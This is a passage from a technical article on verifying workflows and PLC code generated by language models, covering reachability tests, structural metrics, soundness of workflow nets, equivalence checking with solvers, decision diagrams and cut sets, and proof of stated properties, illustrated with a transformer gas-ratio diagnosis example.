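The solver works on a translation of the workflow's conditions, and the running workflow may evaluate them differently. In JavaScript, for example, 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996, so a sample with those amounts of ethylene and ethane fails the test "at least 3", although the exact ratio is 3. JavaScript also compares text character by character. If a form delivers an acetylene reading of 12 as text and the workflow stores the limit of 5 as text, the test "more than 5" fails because "1" comes before "5".

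The engineer therefore runs the solver's sample through the installed workflow and reads the execution log to see which steps ran. If the intended branch ran, this version of the workflow can reach it. If it didn't, another sample may still reach it, and the engineer has to find out whether the translation or the workflow is wrong.

The log should also record the result of each test. In the copy with swapped conclusions, a sample with codes 0-1-0 reaches its branch but receives the wrong diagnosis, "overheating, 150–300 °C". A test that checked only whether the branch had run would miss this error.

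### Fault2Flow's two structural measures

Fault2Flow comes with two measures of how much of the fault tree survives in the workflow. Wang and colleagues call them topological consistency (TC) and end-to-end reachability coverage (E2ERC):

```
TC    = |E_tree ∩ E_workflow| / |E_tree|
E2ERC = |P_covered| / |P_tree|
```

E_tree and E_workflow are the sets of directed connections, or edges, in the fault tree and the workflow. TC is the share of the fault tree's edges that the workflow preserves. P_tree is the set of valid paths through the fault tree, and P_covered is the subset that remains reachable in the workflow. E2ERC is the share of those valid paths that the workflow can still execute.

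TC and E2ERC both divide by what is in the source, so neither score falls when the workflow contains additions. Suppose a fault tree has 12 edges and the workflow keeps them all, but the language model also adds a branch that returns "normal" for unlisted codes. The branch adds three edges: one into a new test, one from the test to "normal", and one from "normal" to the output. TC is still 12/12, but the reverse ratio, which divides the shared edges by all the edges in the workflow, is 12/15, or 0.8. If the tree had four paths and the new branch created a fifth, E2ERC would be 4/4 and its reverse 4/5.

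A sound evaluation would report the share of source edges found in the workflow and the share of workflow edges found in the source, then give the same two figures for paths that an input can take. It would also list every unmatched edge, because a single figure of 0.8 does not show whether the extra edges are harmless. A workflow needs some steps that a fault tree lacks, such as an input form and a calculation of the ratios. It also needs "no" branches, because a fault tree covers only the conditions under which a fault is present. The edges added for these reasons are easy to explain individually, so an edge that nobody can explain is likely an error.

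The scores also depend on how the software pairs workflow steps with parts of the tree, which Wang and colleagues do not describe. Exchanging two conclusions breaks two source edges and lowers TC if the software pairs by name, but leaves TC at 1 if it pairs by position. Even with the best pairing, a workflow that tests ">3" instead of "≥3" can have perfect scores in both directions, because edges do not include thresholds.

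### Results on 16 transformer cases

Wang and colleagues evaluated workflow generation on 16 cases. Nine used the three-ratio method, and seven used the characteristic gas method, which infers a fault from the gases that predominate. Each case started from a fault tree made by experts.

The researchers compared Fault2Flow with direct generation, in which a language model writes the whole workflow. They also had GPT-5 score each workflow for readability and semantic fidelity, meaning how fully it preserved the fault tree's logic.

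| Model and method | Readability | Semantic fidelity | TC | E2ERC | Succeeded/failed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, direct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 14/2 | 21,334 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 12/4 | 19,669 |
| Qwen3-14B, Fault2Flow | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16/0 | 1,869 |
| Qwen3-32B, Fault2Flow | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16/0 | 1,880 |
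| Qwen3-80B, Fault2Flow | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16/0 | 1,800 |
| GPT-4.1, Fault2Flow | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16/0 | 1,888 |

With direct generation, about 30 percent of the source paths were no longer executable. GPT-4.1 lost far more paths than edges because one missing edge breaks every path that runs through it. If each edge independently had a 93 percent chance of being preserved, a path of five edges would remain intact only about 70 percent of the time.

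Some of the workflows counted as "succeeded" must have been incomplete. If the coverage figure is an average over all 16 cases, Qwen3-80B's 14 successes averaged only 0.79 even if its two failures scored zero. Anyone generating workflows directly should therefore run the reachability tests even when the model produces a file that loads and runs.

Fault2Flow's perfect structural scores come partly from its design. Conventional code, not the language model, links the steps, so all the source edges appear in the workflow as long as that code works. This would explain why a 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 both scored exactly 1.00 in the table. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Business Process Modeling* (2024) takes the same approach to business workflows by having models write in POWL, a workflow language whose building blocks rule out certain structural faults. This is a good way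 to design a generator, but a perfect score then mostly confirms that the conventional code has no bugs.

The 16 successful cases are also few and similar to each other. If they were a random sample of fault trees, a true failure rate of up to 17 percent would still be compatible with these results at 95 percent confidence. The cases start from finished trees, so the scores don't measure how well the system reads a standard.

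The semantic fidelity score is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues state that the workflow in their DL/T 722-2014 demonstration behaved in a way "semantically identical" to the fault tree's logic. Identical behaviour should score 1 for fidelity, yet all four Fault2Flow configurations averaged 0.9 on the 16 cases. Both statements could be true, because the demonstration was a separate run. Either the evaluated workflows deviated from their trees or GPT-5 marked down correct ones, and Wang and colleagues list no deviations that would show which happened.

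GPT-4.1's direct workflows are further evidence that the scorer does not reliably measure preserved logic. They received the highest fidelity score in the table, 0.92, although they were missing 29 percent of the source paths and workflows with every path intact scored lower.

Language models have also varied widely in their ability to find errors in workflows. *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes a test of four models on a mortgage process. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received full marks for detecting logical errors, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 failed entirely. A test of four older models on one process is weak evidence about GPT-5, but the wide variation is a reason to test any AI scorer before relying on it. An engineer can do this by planting a known defect in a workflow and checking whether the workflow's score falls.

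### Checking that every run can finish

A workflow that does several things at once can get stuck even if a route is drawn to every result. Suppose the transformer workflow responds to arcing by alerting the control room and ordering a second oil sample, then writes a report when both steps are done. If the language model draws the split as a choice between the two steps, only one runs, and the report step waits forever for the other. The graph search misses this error because every step has a route from the start and a route to the end.

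Researchers describe such behaviour with workflow nets. A run begins with one token, a marker of where work is in progress, in the place "start". A step can run when there is a token in each of its input places. It removes those tokens and puts one in each of its output places. The run is over when a token reaches the place "end". A workflow net is sound if it meets three requirements:

- From every state a run can get into, the run can still reach the end.
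- When a token reaches the end, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every step occurs in at least one possible run.

The waiting report step breaks the first requirement, and a report step that starts too early breaks the second. If the alert and the sample order run in parallel but the report step starts whenever either one finishes, the workflow can reach the end while the other task is still in progress. When that task finishes, the workflow writes a second report, which could send out two crews in a system that issues work orders.

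Before an AI agent workflow runs, the tool *Agentproof* (2026) checks it for dead ends and for routes to an exit. The *Agentproof* paper compares these tests with the soundness checks that Wil van der Aalst developed for business processes.

Soundness has two limits that matter for diagnosis. The usual definition ignores the data and assumes every branch can be taken, so the branch that needs a ratio both below 0.1 and at least 3 counts as reachable. An engineer still needs the solver to detect that contradiction. The definition also requires only that a run can finish, not that it will. A workflow that requests new oil samples until no reading is missing can be sound, because any new sample might be complete. If the laboratory never analyses acetylene, the workflow will request samples indefinitely, so the loop needs a maximum number of attempts.

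Some generated loops have no exit. Chen and colleagues describe a workflow in which one agent analysed material and passed it to a second agent for verification, and the second agent always sent it back. A single run cost $47,000 in model fees before anyone noticed.

### Error rates in generated workflows

Recent studies measure several kinds of error in workflows written by language models, mostly in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), the standard notation for business processes. None of the rates below measures how often the workflows are unsound.

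The weakest models usually fail to produce a valid file. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models 105 process descriptions, five times each, with one chance to correct an invalid file. Six models averaged fewer than 30 valid files out of 105. Most of those six were very small, and all 17 dated from 2024 or early 2025.

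Newer models have largely overcome this problem. In *tok*, Deja (2026) found that four language models wrote valid BPMN for all 87 descriptions he gave them. "Valid" here means the file follows the official format and passes the correctness rules of a common checker, bpmnlint. Deja also planted 1,411 faults in process models, and the same kind of check flagged only 85.8 percent of them, so a valid file can still contain a modelling fault. His own checker, for a notation he designed, flagged 98.2 percent.

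*Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) goes further and runs the generated workflows. For one clearly written policy, each of three models produced 100 workflows, and the researchers compared their results with those of a human-designed workflow. All 100 from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched. Eleven from Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because of structural errors that the system could not repair. GPT-5.1 had no such failures, but 12 of its workflows gave figures about half the correct size because the model had selected one database column where the policy called for a combination. The same kind of mistake in a transformer workflow would attach a threshold to the wrong gas, but every path would still be reachable.

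The clear policy may have made the task easier than usual. *A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language* (Rancea, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that structural correctness declines as processes become more complex, particularly where they branch. It also points out that an intermediate format does not guarantee that the final workflow means the same as the text. Fault2Flow's PASTA tree is one such format.

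People also make mistakes when connecting workflow steps. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from users of 13 workflow frameworks and classified 783 as errors in the workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these errors were visible from the steps and connections alone. The rest depended on how steps behave, for instance when two parallel steps write to the same variable and one value overwrites the other. The proportions may differ for a fixed diagnostic workflow because, unlike most of the workflows studied, it doesn't call language models while it runs. But a transformer workflow that collects readings from two laboratories in parallel could still lose one reading if the other overwrites it.

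APSIS, a tool by Chen and colleagues, adds such behaviour to the graph before searching it. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84 percent of the errors, and 91 percent of its warnings were correct. Its behaviour checks found 46 errors that the structural checks missed. Chen and colleagues tested only errors that leave a trace in the workflow's definition, so the tool would probably find a smaller share of all errors.

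### Attaching a proof to each verdict

A claim that a result is reachable is easy to review if the evidence is included. For partial discharge, the record could contain a sample with 500 of hydrogen, 20 of methane, 40 of ethane, 20 of ethylene and 1 of acetylene, the conditions it meets, and the log of the run. A reviewer can calculate the ratios of acetylene to ethylene (0.05), methane to hydrogen (0.04) and ethylene to ethane (0.5), and repeat the test without trusting the model that produced it.

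*An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (Jaradat, Ghali and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on circuit boards for AI servers. These boards have hundreds of signals that indicate faults, such as a failed power supply, and a fault can go unnoticed if its signal doesn't reach a controller. Engineers normally trace the signals by hand, which can take several weeks per board.

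In the new system, a language model identifies the controllers and works out what other components do, such as passing signals through or measuring a voltage and reporting it. Conventional software then searches the design tool's exact list of electrical connections. It reports a signal as monitored only if it finds a complete path to a controller, and it records that path on a card for the reviewer. The search skips power supply lines because they connect to so many components that almost every signal would appear to reach every controller.

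The researchers compared the system's results with engineers' judgments of 421 signals on five boards, of which 369 were monitored and 52 were not. Searching only for direct connections found 40.7 percent of the monitored signals. Recognising that one signal can have several names raised this to 64.2 percent, and following paths through other components raised it to 89.4 percent. The system never reported an unmonitored signal as monitored.

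The analysis left 91 signals without a proof. These were all 52 unmonitored signals and 39 monitored ones that it had failed to prove were monitored. An engineer could therefore review 91 signals instead of 421. The 39 extra signals took some time to review, but wrongly reporting even one signal as monitored would have hidden a real gap in monitoring.

Jaradat and colleagues also tested the system with three different language models on one board with 47 signals, running each model five times. Precision was 100 percent in every run. Recall, the share of monitored signals found, averaged 83.6, 83.0 and 72.1 percent for the three models, and depended on how well each model identified what the components did. A weaker model mostly left the engineer with more signals to review.

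The perfect precision was measured on only 52 unmonitored signals, and the researchers put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 5.8 percent. The board used to compare models had only 14 such signals, for which a similar calculation gives a limit of about 19 percent. A recorded path does not rule out a false positive, because the path is valid only if every connection in it is. If the language model mistakes a component for one that reports a voltage to the controller, the search can return a complete path that does not exist on the board. The corresponding mistake in a transformer workflow would be a condition translated wrongly for the solver, and running the solver's sample through the installed workflow can expose it.

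## Checking that the generated logic is equivalent to its source model

The reachability test shows that some gas sample leads to each diagnosis, but the diagnosis may be wrong for that sample, as in the copy with exchanged conclusions. To rule out such errors, an engineer has to show that the workflow gives the same result as the frozen source model for every input. This equivalence check produces either a proof or a counterexample, an input for which the two results differ.

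Matching connections in two diagrams do not prove that their logic is equivalent, because a threshold can still be wrong. Diagrams with different connections can also behave identically. For example, "(A and B) or C" takes two gates and "(A or C) and (B or C)" takes three, but both are true when C is true, and both reduce to "A and B" when C is false.

Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, define two fault trees as equivalent if the same basic failures always produce the same outcome in both. They also show that equivalent trees can imply different causes for a particular failure, because the intermediate gates represent real subsystems. If the workflow shows a technician intermediate findings, such as "discharge present", the engineer should compare those as well.

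Asking a language model whether the generated logic is equivalent to its source model is no substitute for proving it. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) reports that leading models become significantly worse at judging whether two programs are equivalent after even simple rewrites of the code.

### Setting up the comparison

Let x be a set of five gas readings, S(x) the source model's result and W(x) the workflow's result. The engineer wants to show that S(x) = W(x) for every x that can occur.

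Before the check, an engineer has to list what each field in the workflow represents in the source model. If the workflow stores hydrogen in a field called "gas2" and the engineer lists "gas2" as methane, a correct workflow will fail the check, and one that swaps the two gases could pass. The check does not verify the list, so a second person should review it.

The possible inputs also have to include missing readings, because otherwise the proof doesn't cover the planted missing acetylene reading. A formal description of the workflow has to reproduce how the platform handles such readings. In JavaScript, `null` (an empty value) divided by 200 gives 0, so the workflow proceeds as if there were no acetylene. A dash divided by 200 gives "not a number", which fails every comparison, so the workflow takes the ELSE branch.

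A check limited to inputs that have a result in the source model would accept any output from the generated logic on all other inputs. The engineer should therefore search separately for inputs that have no result in the source model.

### Comparing every case in a small table

The simplest check is to run the generated logic and its source model on every case and compare the results. For the fault table, a script can do this for all 64 combinations of defined and undefined codes in well under a second. This reveals the "normal" branch, the swapped conclusions and the missing arc discharge. It doesn't reveal the wrong boundary, because that error occurs earlier, when the workflow turns a ratio into a code.

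To include the boundaries, the engineer lists every threshold in either piece of logic, then tests one value at each threshold and one in each range below, between and above them. Thresholds at 0.1, 1 and 3 give seven values per ratio, or eight with "undefined", so three ratios need 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 cases. Matching results in all of them prove the two pieces of logic equivalent as long as every condition in the logic compares a single ratio with a constant, because neither result can then change between two neighbouring thresholds.

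A script can also test the platform's own arithmetic exhaustively. Readings with two significant figures can take 540 values from 0.10 to 99,000 microlitres per litre, which makes 291,600 pairs for each ratio. The script can run every pair through the workflow's actual expression and compare the resulting code with one calculated in exact fractions. Only 174 of the pairs have a ratio of exactly 3, so a test of 1,000 random pairs would miss all of them more than half the time.

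This works only because each ratio uses two gases; all five together have about 46 trillion combinations. A computer can test every combination of 20 on/off inputs, but not of 60.

### Asking a solver for a difference

For larger logic without memory, the engineer can use an SMT solver, the kind of program that found inputs for the reachability test, to search for a valid input x for which S(x) and W(x) differ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, so the two are equivalent for all valid inputs. If it returns "satisfiable", it provides a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

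The planted boundary defect is in the rules that turn the ratio of ethylene to ethane into a code. Written without division, as in the reachability test, the rules are:

```
Source model
  code 2:  ethylene >= 3 × ethane
  code 1:  ethylene >= ethane  and  ethylene < 3 × ethane

Workflow
  code 2:  ethylene >  3 × ethane
  code 1:  ethylene >= ethane  and  ethylene < 3 × ethane
```

The source model and the workflow can differ only when ethylene is exactly three times ethane. For example, the solver might return 100 of hydrogen, 200 of methane, 50 of ethane, 150 of ethylene and 3 of acetylene, which gives ratios of 0.02, 2 and 3. The source model then gives codes 0-2-2 and reports overheating above 700 °C, but the workflow has no code for the third ratio and reports an internal fault.

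One counterexample doesn't show whether there are others. The engineer can add the condition "ethylene is not exactly three times ethane" and run the check again. If the result is now "unsatisfiable", the logic and its source model differ only at that boundary. After correcting the workflow, the engineer repeats the check without the added condition.

The same question finds four of the other five planted defects. The counterexamples might look like this, with the ratios in the usual order:

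| Defect | Ratios | Source model | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 0.02, 2, 3 | Overheating above 700 °C | Internal fault |
| "Normal" by default | 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | Refer to an expert | Normal |
| Exchanged conclusions | 0.05, 0.04, 0.5 | Partial discharge | Overheating, 150–300 °C |
| Contradictory condition | 5, 0.5, 2 | Arc discharge | Internal fault |
| Missing acetylene reading | Undefined, 2, 4 | No diagnosis | Overheating above 700 °C |
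| Misread threshold | None found | Same as workflow | Same as source model |

The misread threshold passes because the source model contains the same error.

A proof may not hold on the platform, because queries usually treat readings as exact numbers and ignore JavaScript's rounding. Solvers can reproduce the rounding, but usually take much longer. Division by zero can also make a proof misleading, because SMT-LIB, the solvers' common input language, allows it to have any value as long as the same division always gives the same value. A solver could therefore prove that the model and the generated logic agree on a sample without ethylene, although the real controller would stop with an error. The engineer should add a separate branch for undefined ratios to both the model and the generated logic.

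### Decision diagrams

Interlocks often consist of many yes/no conditions and little arithmetic. For these, software can convert the source model and the generated logic into binary decision diagrams, which test the conditions one at a time in the same fixed order. The software merges identical parts of each diagram and removes any test that does not affect the result. For a given order, every piece of logic has exactly one such diagram, so the model and the generated logic are equivalent if and only if their diagrams are the same.

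With the order A, B, C, the diagram for "(A and B) or C" starts by testing A. If A is true, it tests B, and the result is true if B is true too. In all other cases, the result depends on C. The diagram for "(A or C) and (B or C)" has the same three tests.

The diagram can become enormous if the order is poor. It also treats "ratio below 0.1" and "ratio at least 3" as independent switches that could both be on. Two equivalent workflows might then have different diagrams because they respond differently to a combination that no sample can produce, so the engineer has to exclude such combinations before comparing the diagrams.

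### Comparing fault trees by their minimal cut sets

Safety engineers can compare fault trees by their minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed to do so. For "(A and B) or C", the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {C}.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) explains the MOCUS algorithm, which finds these sets from the top down. It replaces each gate with its inputs, writing the inputs of an AND gate in one row and those of an OR gate in separate rows. For "(A or C) and (B or C)", this produces {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {C}. C alone is enough, so the two larger sets containing C are redundant, and removing them leaves {A, B} and {C} again. In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, the top event occurs exactly when every event in at least one minimal cut set occurs. Two such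 trees with the same minimal cut sets are therefore equivalent.

Kim and colleagues propose this comparison for fault trees that a language model has helped to build. Software first applies a naming convention to the events in the generated tree and in an expert's reference tree, then extracts and compares the minimal cut sets. Precision is the share of the generated sets that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference sets that are in the generated tree. F1 combines them:

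```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the reference is "(A and B) or C" and the generated tree has the sets {A}, {B} and {C}. Only {C} matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Caltais and colleagues describe a tree with the same shape as the reference for a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish when someone rings a "fish doorbell". The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to ring. With the generated tree's logic, the lock would stay shut whenever the public failed to ring, even if the operator rang.

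Kim and colleagues also match each leftover generated set with the most similar leftover reference set. They use Jaccard similarity, the number of shared events divided by the number of events that appear in at least one of the sets. If the generated set is {A} and the reference set is {A, B}, the similarity is 1/2, and the analyst can see that B is missing. They have not yet reported any scores.

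Only a perfect F1 score proves equivalence, and a tree with a high score can still contain a serious error. In an example from Jahanian, a safety system has two valves, either of which can contain the hazard, and two detection paths, either of which can trigger the valves. The system has seven minimal cut sets. If a generated tree omitted the case in which both valves fail, it would still match the other six and score 0.92. But with Jahanian's failure rates, that case accounts for about 95 percent of the probability that the system is unavailable. If the tree instead treated the failure of one detection path as enough to disable the system, its score would drop to 0.15, even though this mistake overstates the danger.

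The comparison also depends on the naming convention. Equivalent trees appear different if one pump has two names. If two redundant pumps share a name, "both pumps fail" becomes a single failure, and the comparison can miss an error in how the generated tree combines the two failures.

#### Negated and exclusive conditions

Minimal cut sets are less reliable when a fault tree contains negations. Jahanian describes a gas leak that can cause an explosion in two ways. If the isolation valve fails to close, gas can reach an ignition source. If the isolation valve closes but the relief valve fails, pressure can rupture the pipe near a second source that is always lit. The second case requires the isolation valve to work, so its set contains the negation of that valve's failure.

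Some tools remove the negated failure because valves usually work. When each failure has a probability of 5 percent, this raises the calculated probability of an explosion only from 0.0025 to about 0.0026. But for a leak where both valves fail and the first source doesn't ignite, the simplified tree gives an explosion and the original tree doesn't.

Other tools list every prime implicant, which is a minimal combination that is logically sufficient. For the gas leak, this adds a third set, in which a leak, a failed relief valve and ignition at the first source cause an explosion whether or not the isolation valve closes. If one tool lists two sets and another lists three, precision can be 2/3 even though the trees behave identically.

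The ratio table has negated conditions and conditions that exclude one another. Arc discharge requires an acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 3 and a methane/hydrogen ratio that is not at least 1. A tool that drops the negation keeps only the first condition, so a faulty workflow that reports plain arc discharge for every sample meeting that condition would have the same cut set as the correct workflow and get a perfect score. Cut set software also doesn't account for the fact that "at least 3" implies "at least 1", so it treats {at least 3} and {at least 1, at least 3} as different sets. Exhaustive comparison or a solver is better for a diagnostic table.

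### Comparing logic that has memory

*Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) defines two PLC programs as equivalent if the same sequence of sensor readings always produces the same sequence of outputs. The definition uses sequences because the outputs of a program with memory also depend on earlier readings. Regression verification compares a new version of a program with the old one, which serves as the specification. An engineer can compare generated code with its source model in the same way if the model is executable, for example as a state machine.

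Suppose an alarm must sound after pressure has been high for 50 scans in a row. The source model counts up from 0 and the generated program counts down from 50, and both reset when the pressure is normal. To compare them, the engineer combines them into one program, known as a product program, that gives both the same readings. The proof uses the statement "the two counters add up to 50":

- It is true at the start, because 0 + 50 = 50.
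- If it is true before a scan, it is true afterwards. High pressure adds 1 to one counter and subtracts 1 from the other until they reach 50 and 0, where they stay. Normal pressure resets both.
- Whenever it is true, one counter has reached 50 exactly when the other has reached 0, so the alarms agree.

By induction, the alarms agree after any number of scans. Beckert and colleagues call a statement that links the two programs' memories a coupling invariant. Without it, a solver could start from an impossible state, such as counters at 50 and 20, and report a difference that never occurs. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and the researchers leave it to a model checker called nuXmv. With its invariant generation switched off, the tool could not solve even the smaller problems in their case study.

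That case study was a laboratory machine that picks up, stamps and sorts workpieces, with 16 documented versions. The method succeeded for every change the researchers examined, but the time it took ranged from 4 seconds to 155 hours. It also revealed errors. In four cases, new code delayed the machine's response by one scan per workpiece, which testing had missed because a scan lasted only 4 milliseconds. One version lacked a safety fix, so the crane could try to grab a workpiece that was still moving.

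Many changes are meant to alter some behaviour, so Beckert and colleagues also allow equivalence under stated conditions. After the machine gained a stamp for metal workpieces, they proved that the program behaved as before as long as no metal arrived and nobody used the new buttons in certain ways. When one angle sensor replaced three position switches, they matched each switch to a range of angles, such as 90 to 95 degrees, and used those ranges to compare the outputs.

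Other differences depend on inputs that the equipment cannot produce. The crane cannot be in two positions at once, for example, but a model checker will consider that case unless it is excluded. The researchers could prove one optimised program equivalent to its predecessor only after they added a small model of the crane's movement. The proof then took between 2 and 21 minutes. If such a model is wrong, it can exclude inputs that do occur, so it needs as much review as the source model.

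Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, check a property weaker than equivalence. The new program must still do everything the old one did, but it may do more. Their tool converts both programs to Petri nets, the token diagrams on which workflow nets are based. It cuts each loop so that a finite number of paths remains. Then, for each path in the old program, it looks for a path in the new one with the same condition and effect.

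The researchers tested the tool on 80 programs from OSCAT, an open-source PLC library, and their upgraded versions. It confirmed nearly 90 percent of the upgrades as equivalent. Average times ranged from 1.4 seconds for the basic programs to 6.1 seconds for the complex ones, about a quarter of the time taken by an earlier tool, verifAPS. A finding of equivalence is meant to be conclusive, but the tool may reject programs that are in fact equivalent, such as one that splits a loop into two or replaces a multiplication with additions and shifts. It cannot handle timers and works only with integers and yes/no values, which rules out much of the logic in a real plant, including decimal gas ratios.

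A check that the generated logic contains all of the source model's behavior can pass even if the logic also adds behavior that the model lacks. The engineer should therefore check containment in both directions, because an extra branch that opens a valve can be as dangerous as a missing one.

### Checking each translation

The tool translates a source model into a workflow, much as a compiler translates source code into machine code. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking each output of a compiler instead of proving in advance that the compiler is always right. Proving a compiler correct is very hard, and engineers become reluctant to improve it because even a minor revision means redoing the proof.

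One method uses an analyser that describes the source and the translated program in the same mathematical form and tries to prove that the translation implements the source. If it succeeds, it writes out the proof and a second, much simpler program checks it, so people have to trust the small proof checker but not the compiler or most of the analyser. If it fails, it produces a scenario in which the two behave differently.

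Pnueli and colleagues demonstrate this on a translation from SIGNAL, a language for reactive systems, to C. Their example program reads a number and counts down from it. Each step in SIGNAL becomes several C statements, and partway through these statements the variables don't match the source, so the researchers compare the two programs only when the C code has finished a step. The corresponding point in the transformer workflow is when it delivers a diagnosis. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, describes a fully automatic tool, CVT, that applies the idea to generated C code and uses binary decision diagrams in its proofs.

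This approach suits language models even better than it suits compilers, because nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly, and its supplier may replace it at any time. An equivalence check needs only the source model and the generated workflow. The result applies only to that workflow, so the engineer has to repeat the check after every regeneration.

### Equivalence proofs for code translated by language models

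Not every recent translator includes such a proof. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins, 2026) describes a system that translates programs for Rockwell controllers, written in ladder logic, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay circuits, into programs for Siemens controllers. The system creates one Siemens version from the Rockwell program and another from the language model's description of it, then rejects the translation if the two texts are not similar enough.

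On one test program, the system correctly translated 396 of 437 elements (90.6 percent), including 89 of 96 arithmetic and comparison operations. It did worst on branches, with 35 of 41 correct. Text similarity is a poor way to detect the remaining errors because two versions that differ only in ">3" and "≥3" are almost identical as text. Also, if the model misreads the program, its description may contain the same mistake.

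Other projects run both programs and look for a difference. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a system that translates C programs into Rust, then tests the translation by fuzzing, which means running both programs on many automatically varied inputs. Any counterexample goes back to the language model for another attempt. If the fuzzer finds none within its time limit, the translation counts as a success. Passing this test is much stronger evidence of equivalence than textual similarity, but a fuzzer could still miss a difference that appears only at a ratio of exactly 3.

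*Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel, from C to Rust and accepts a translation only with a formal, symbolic proof that it is equivalent to the original. The paper identifies one earlier language-model translator, VERT, that also uses formal checks. VERT's proofs cover only a limited number of steps, so a proof covering 40 scans would miss an error in an alarm that sounds after 50 scans. They also don't scale to complex data structures.

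Another option is to prove the translation rules correct. When a language model repeatedly makes the same change while translating Fortran to Python, *ForTress* (2026) turns that change into a fixed rule. For some rules, the system also uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to state what the translation must preserve. This approach would suit Fault2Flow's fixed conversion from fault tree to workflow. However, a language model also helps write the formal descriptions of Fortran and Python in *ForTress*. If a description is wrong about how Python handles a missing value, a valid proof about it does not apply to real Python.

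Language models can help write the proofs too, as in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) and *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026). A proof checker limits the risk by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. The engineer still has to read the statement being proved, since a model could prove something weaker than equivalence.

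*ITPEval* (2026) shows that software accepting a translation is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Five language models translated mathematical statements into Lean, which accepted 322 of the results as well formed. An automatic check proved only 174 of these, or 54 percent, equivalent to the reference. The rate was 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the other 148 may be correct, because the check cannot prove every true equivalence.

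Even a formal check depends on translating the program correctly into the solver's language. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) points out that several existing PLC verifiers assume this translation is correct, and describes a tool that checks it. The tool's developers also ran another verifier, PLCverif, on the same programs and properties, and the two tools agreed on all 207 program variants that PLCverif covered. An engineer without such a tool can run the 512 threshold cases on both the solver's version of the transformer workflow and the installed one. If the results differ, the proof was about a different program from the one the utility is about to release.

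## Proving stated properties when there is no formal source model

When a language model writes PLC code directly from prose, there is no formal source model to compare the code with, but an engineer can still prove individual properties of the code, such as "the two valves are never open together". A model checker looks for violations in every state the program can reach.

A proof covers only what the property states, so a program can satisfy every stated property and still be wrong in a case none of them mentions. For example, Tu and colleagues describe a generated program that compiled but let a low-flow setpoint override the transmitter-fault setpoint, which should have had priority. A proof could have caught this error only if someone had written a property about that priority.

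An engineer first writes the properties, and software translates them and the code into the model checker's language. The model checker then searches for a violation. If it finds one, someone reads the counterexample to work out the cause. The engineer or the language model then repairs the code and repeats all the checks.

LLM4PLC, a 2024 system, returns compiler errors and model-checking results to a language model, and a user guides the model's repeated attempts to write control code. Agents4PLC divides the work among several AI agents and checks their code with PLCverif, an open-source verifier from the physics laboratory CERN.

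Tu and colleagues compared LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC with their own system, SemaPLC, on 117 small programming tasks using seven language models. They used PLCverif to check the code against properties that none of the systems had seen. On average, LLM4PLC passed 30.2 percent of the tasks, Agents4PLC 63.9 percent and SemaPLC 72.6 percent. Without its tools and PLC instructions, SemaPLC still passed 55.3 percent, more than LLM4PLC, so having a model checker in the loop does not guarantee better code. LLM4PLC may have scored low partly because it relies on a user's guidance. Agents4PLC took 454 seconds per task, partly because of its formal checks, while SemaPLC, which runs no formal verifier while it writes code, took 71. The researchers did not measure how much the scores vary between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

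### Writing the properties

In the reactor example, the requirement for the acid valve becomes this property:

```
AcidValve implies (Level > 20 AND Level < 90)
```

A program that never opens the valve satisfies this property. The engineer therefore also needs a property that defines when the valve must open, and the narrative may not be clear about that.

The verifier described in *ESBMC-PLC* accepts five kinds of property:

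| Kind | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Whenever the acid valve is open, the level is within its limits | A valve that never opens also satisfies it |
| Absence | The burner is never on while the fan is off | It doesn't require the burner ever to start |
| Mutual exclusion | At most one of three pumps runs | "All three never run together" would allow two |
| Reachability | Some sequence of inputs starts the second pump | The engineer wants an example here, not a proof |
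| Response | The alarm sounds within five scans of high pressure | The count restarts whenever the pressure drops |

Response properties are easy to misread because the verifier counts only consecutive scans in which the trigger is present without the response. Suppose a motor must start within two scans of a button press. If the operator releases the button after one scan, the count returns to zero, and the property holds even if the motor never starts. To catch this, the engineer has to define a trigger that stays on after the operator releases the button.

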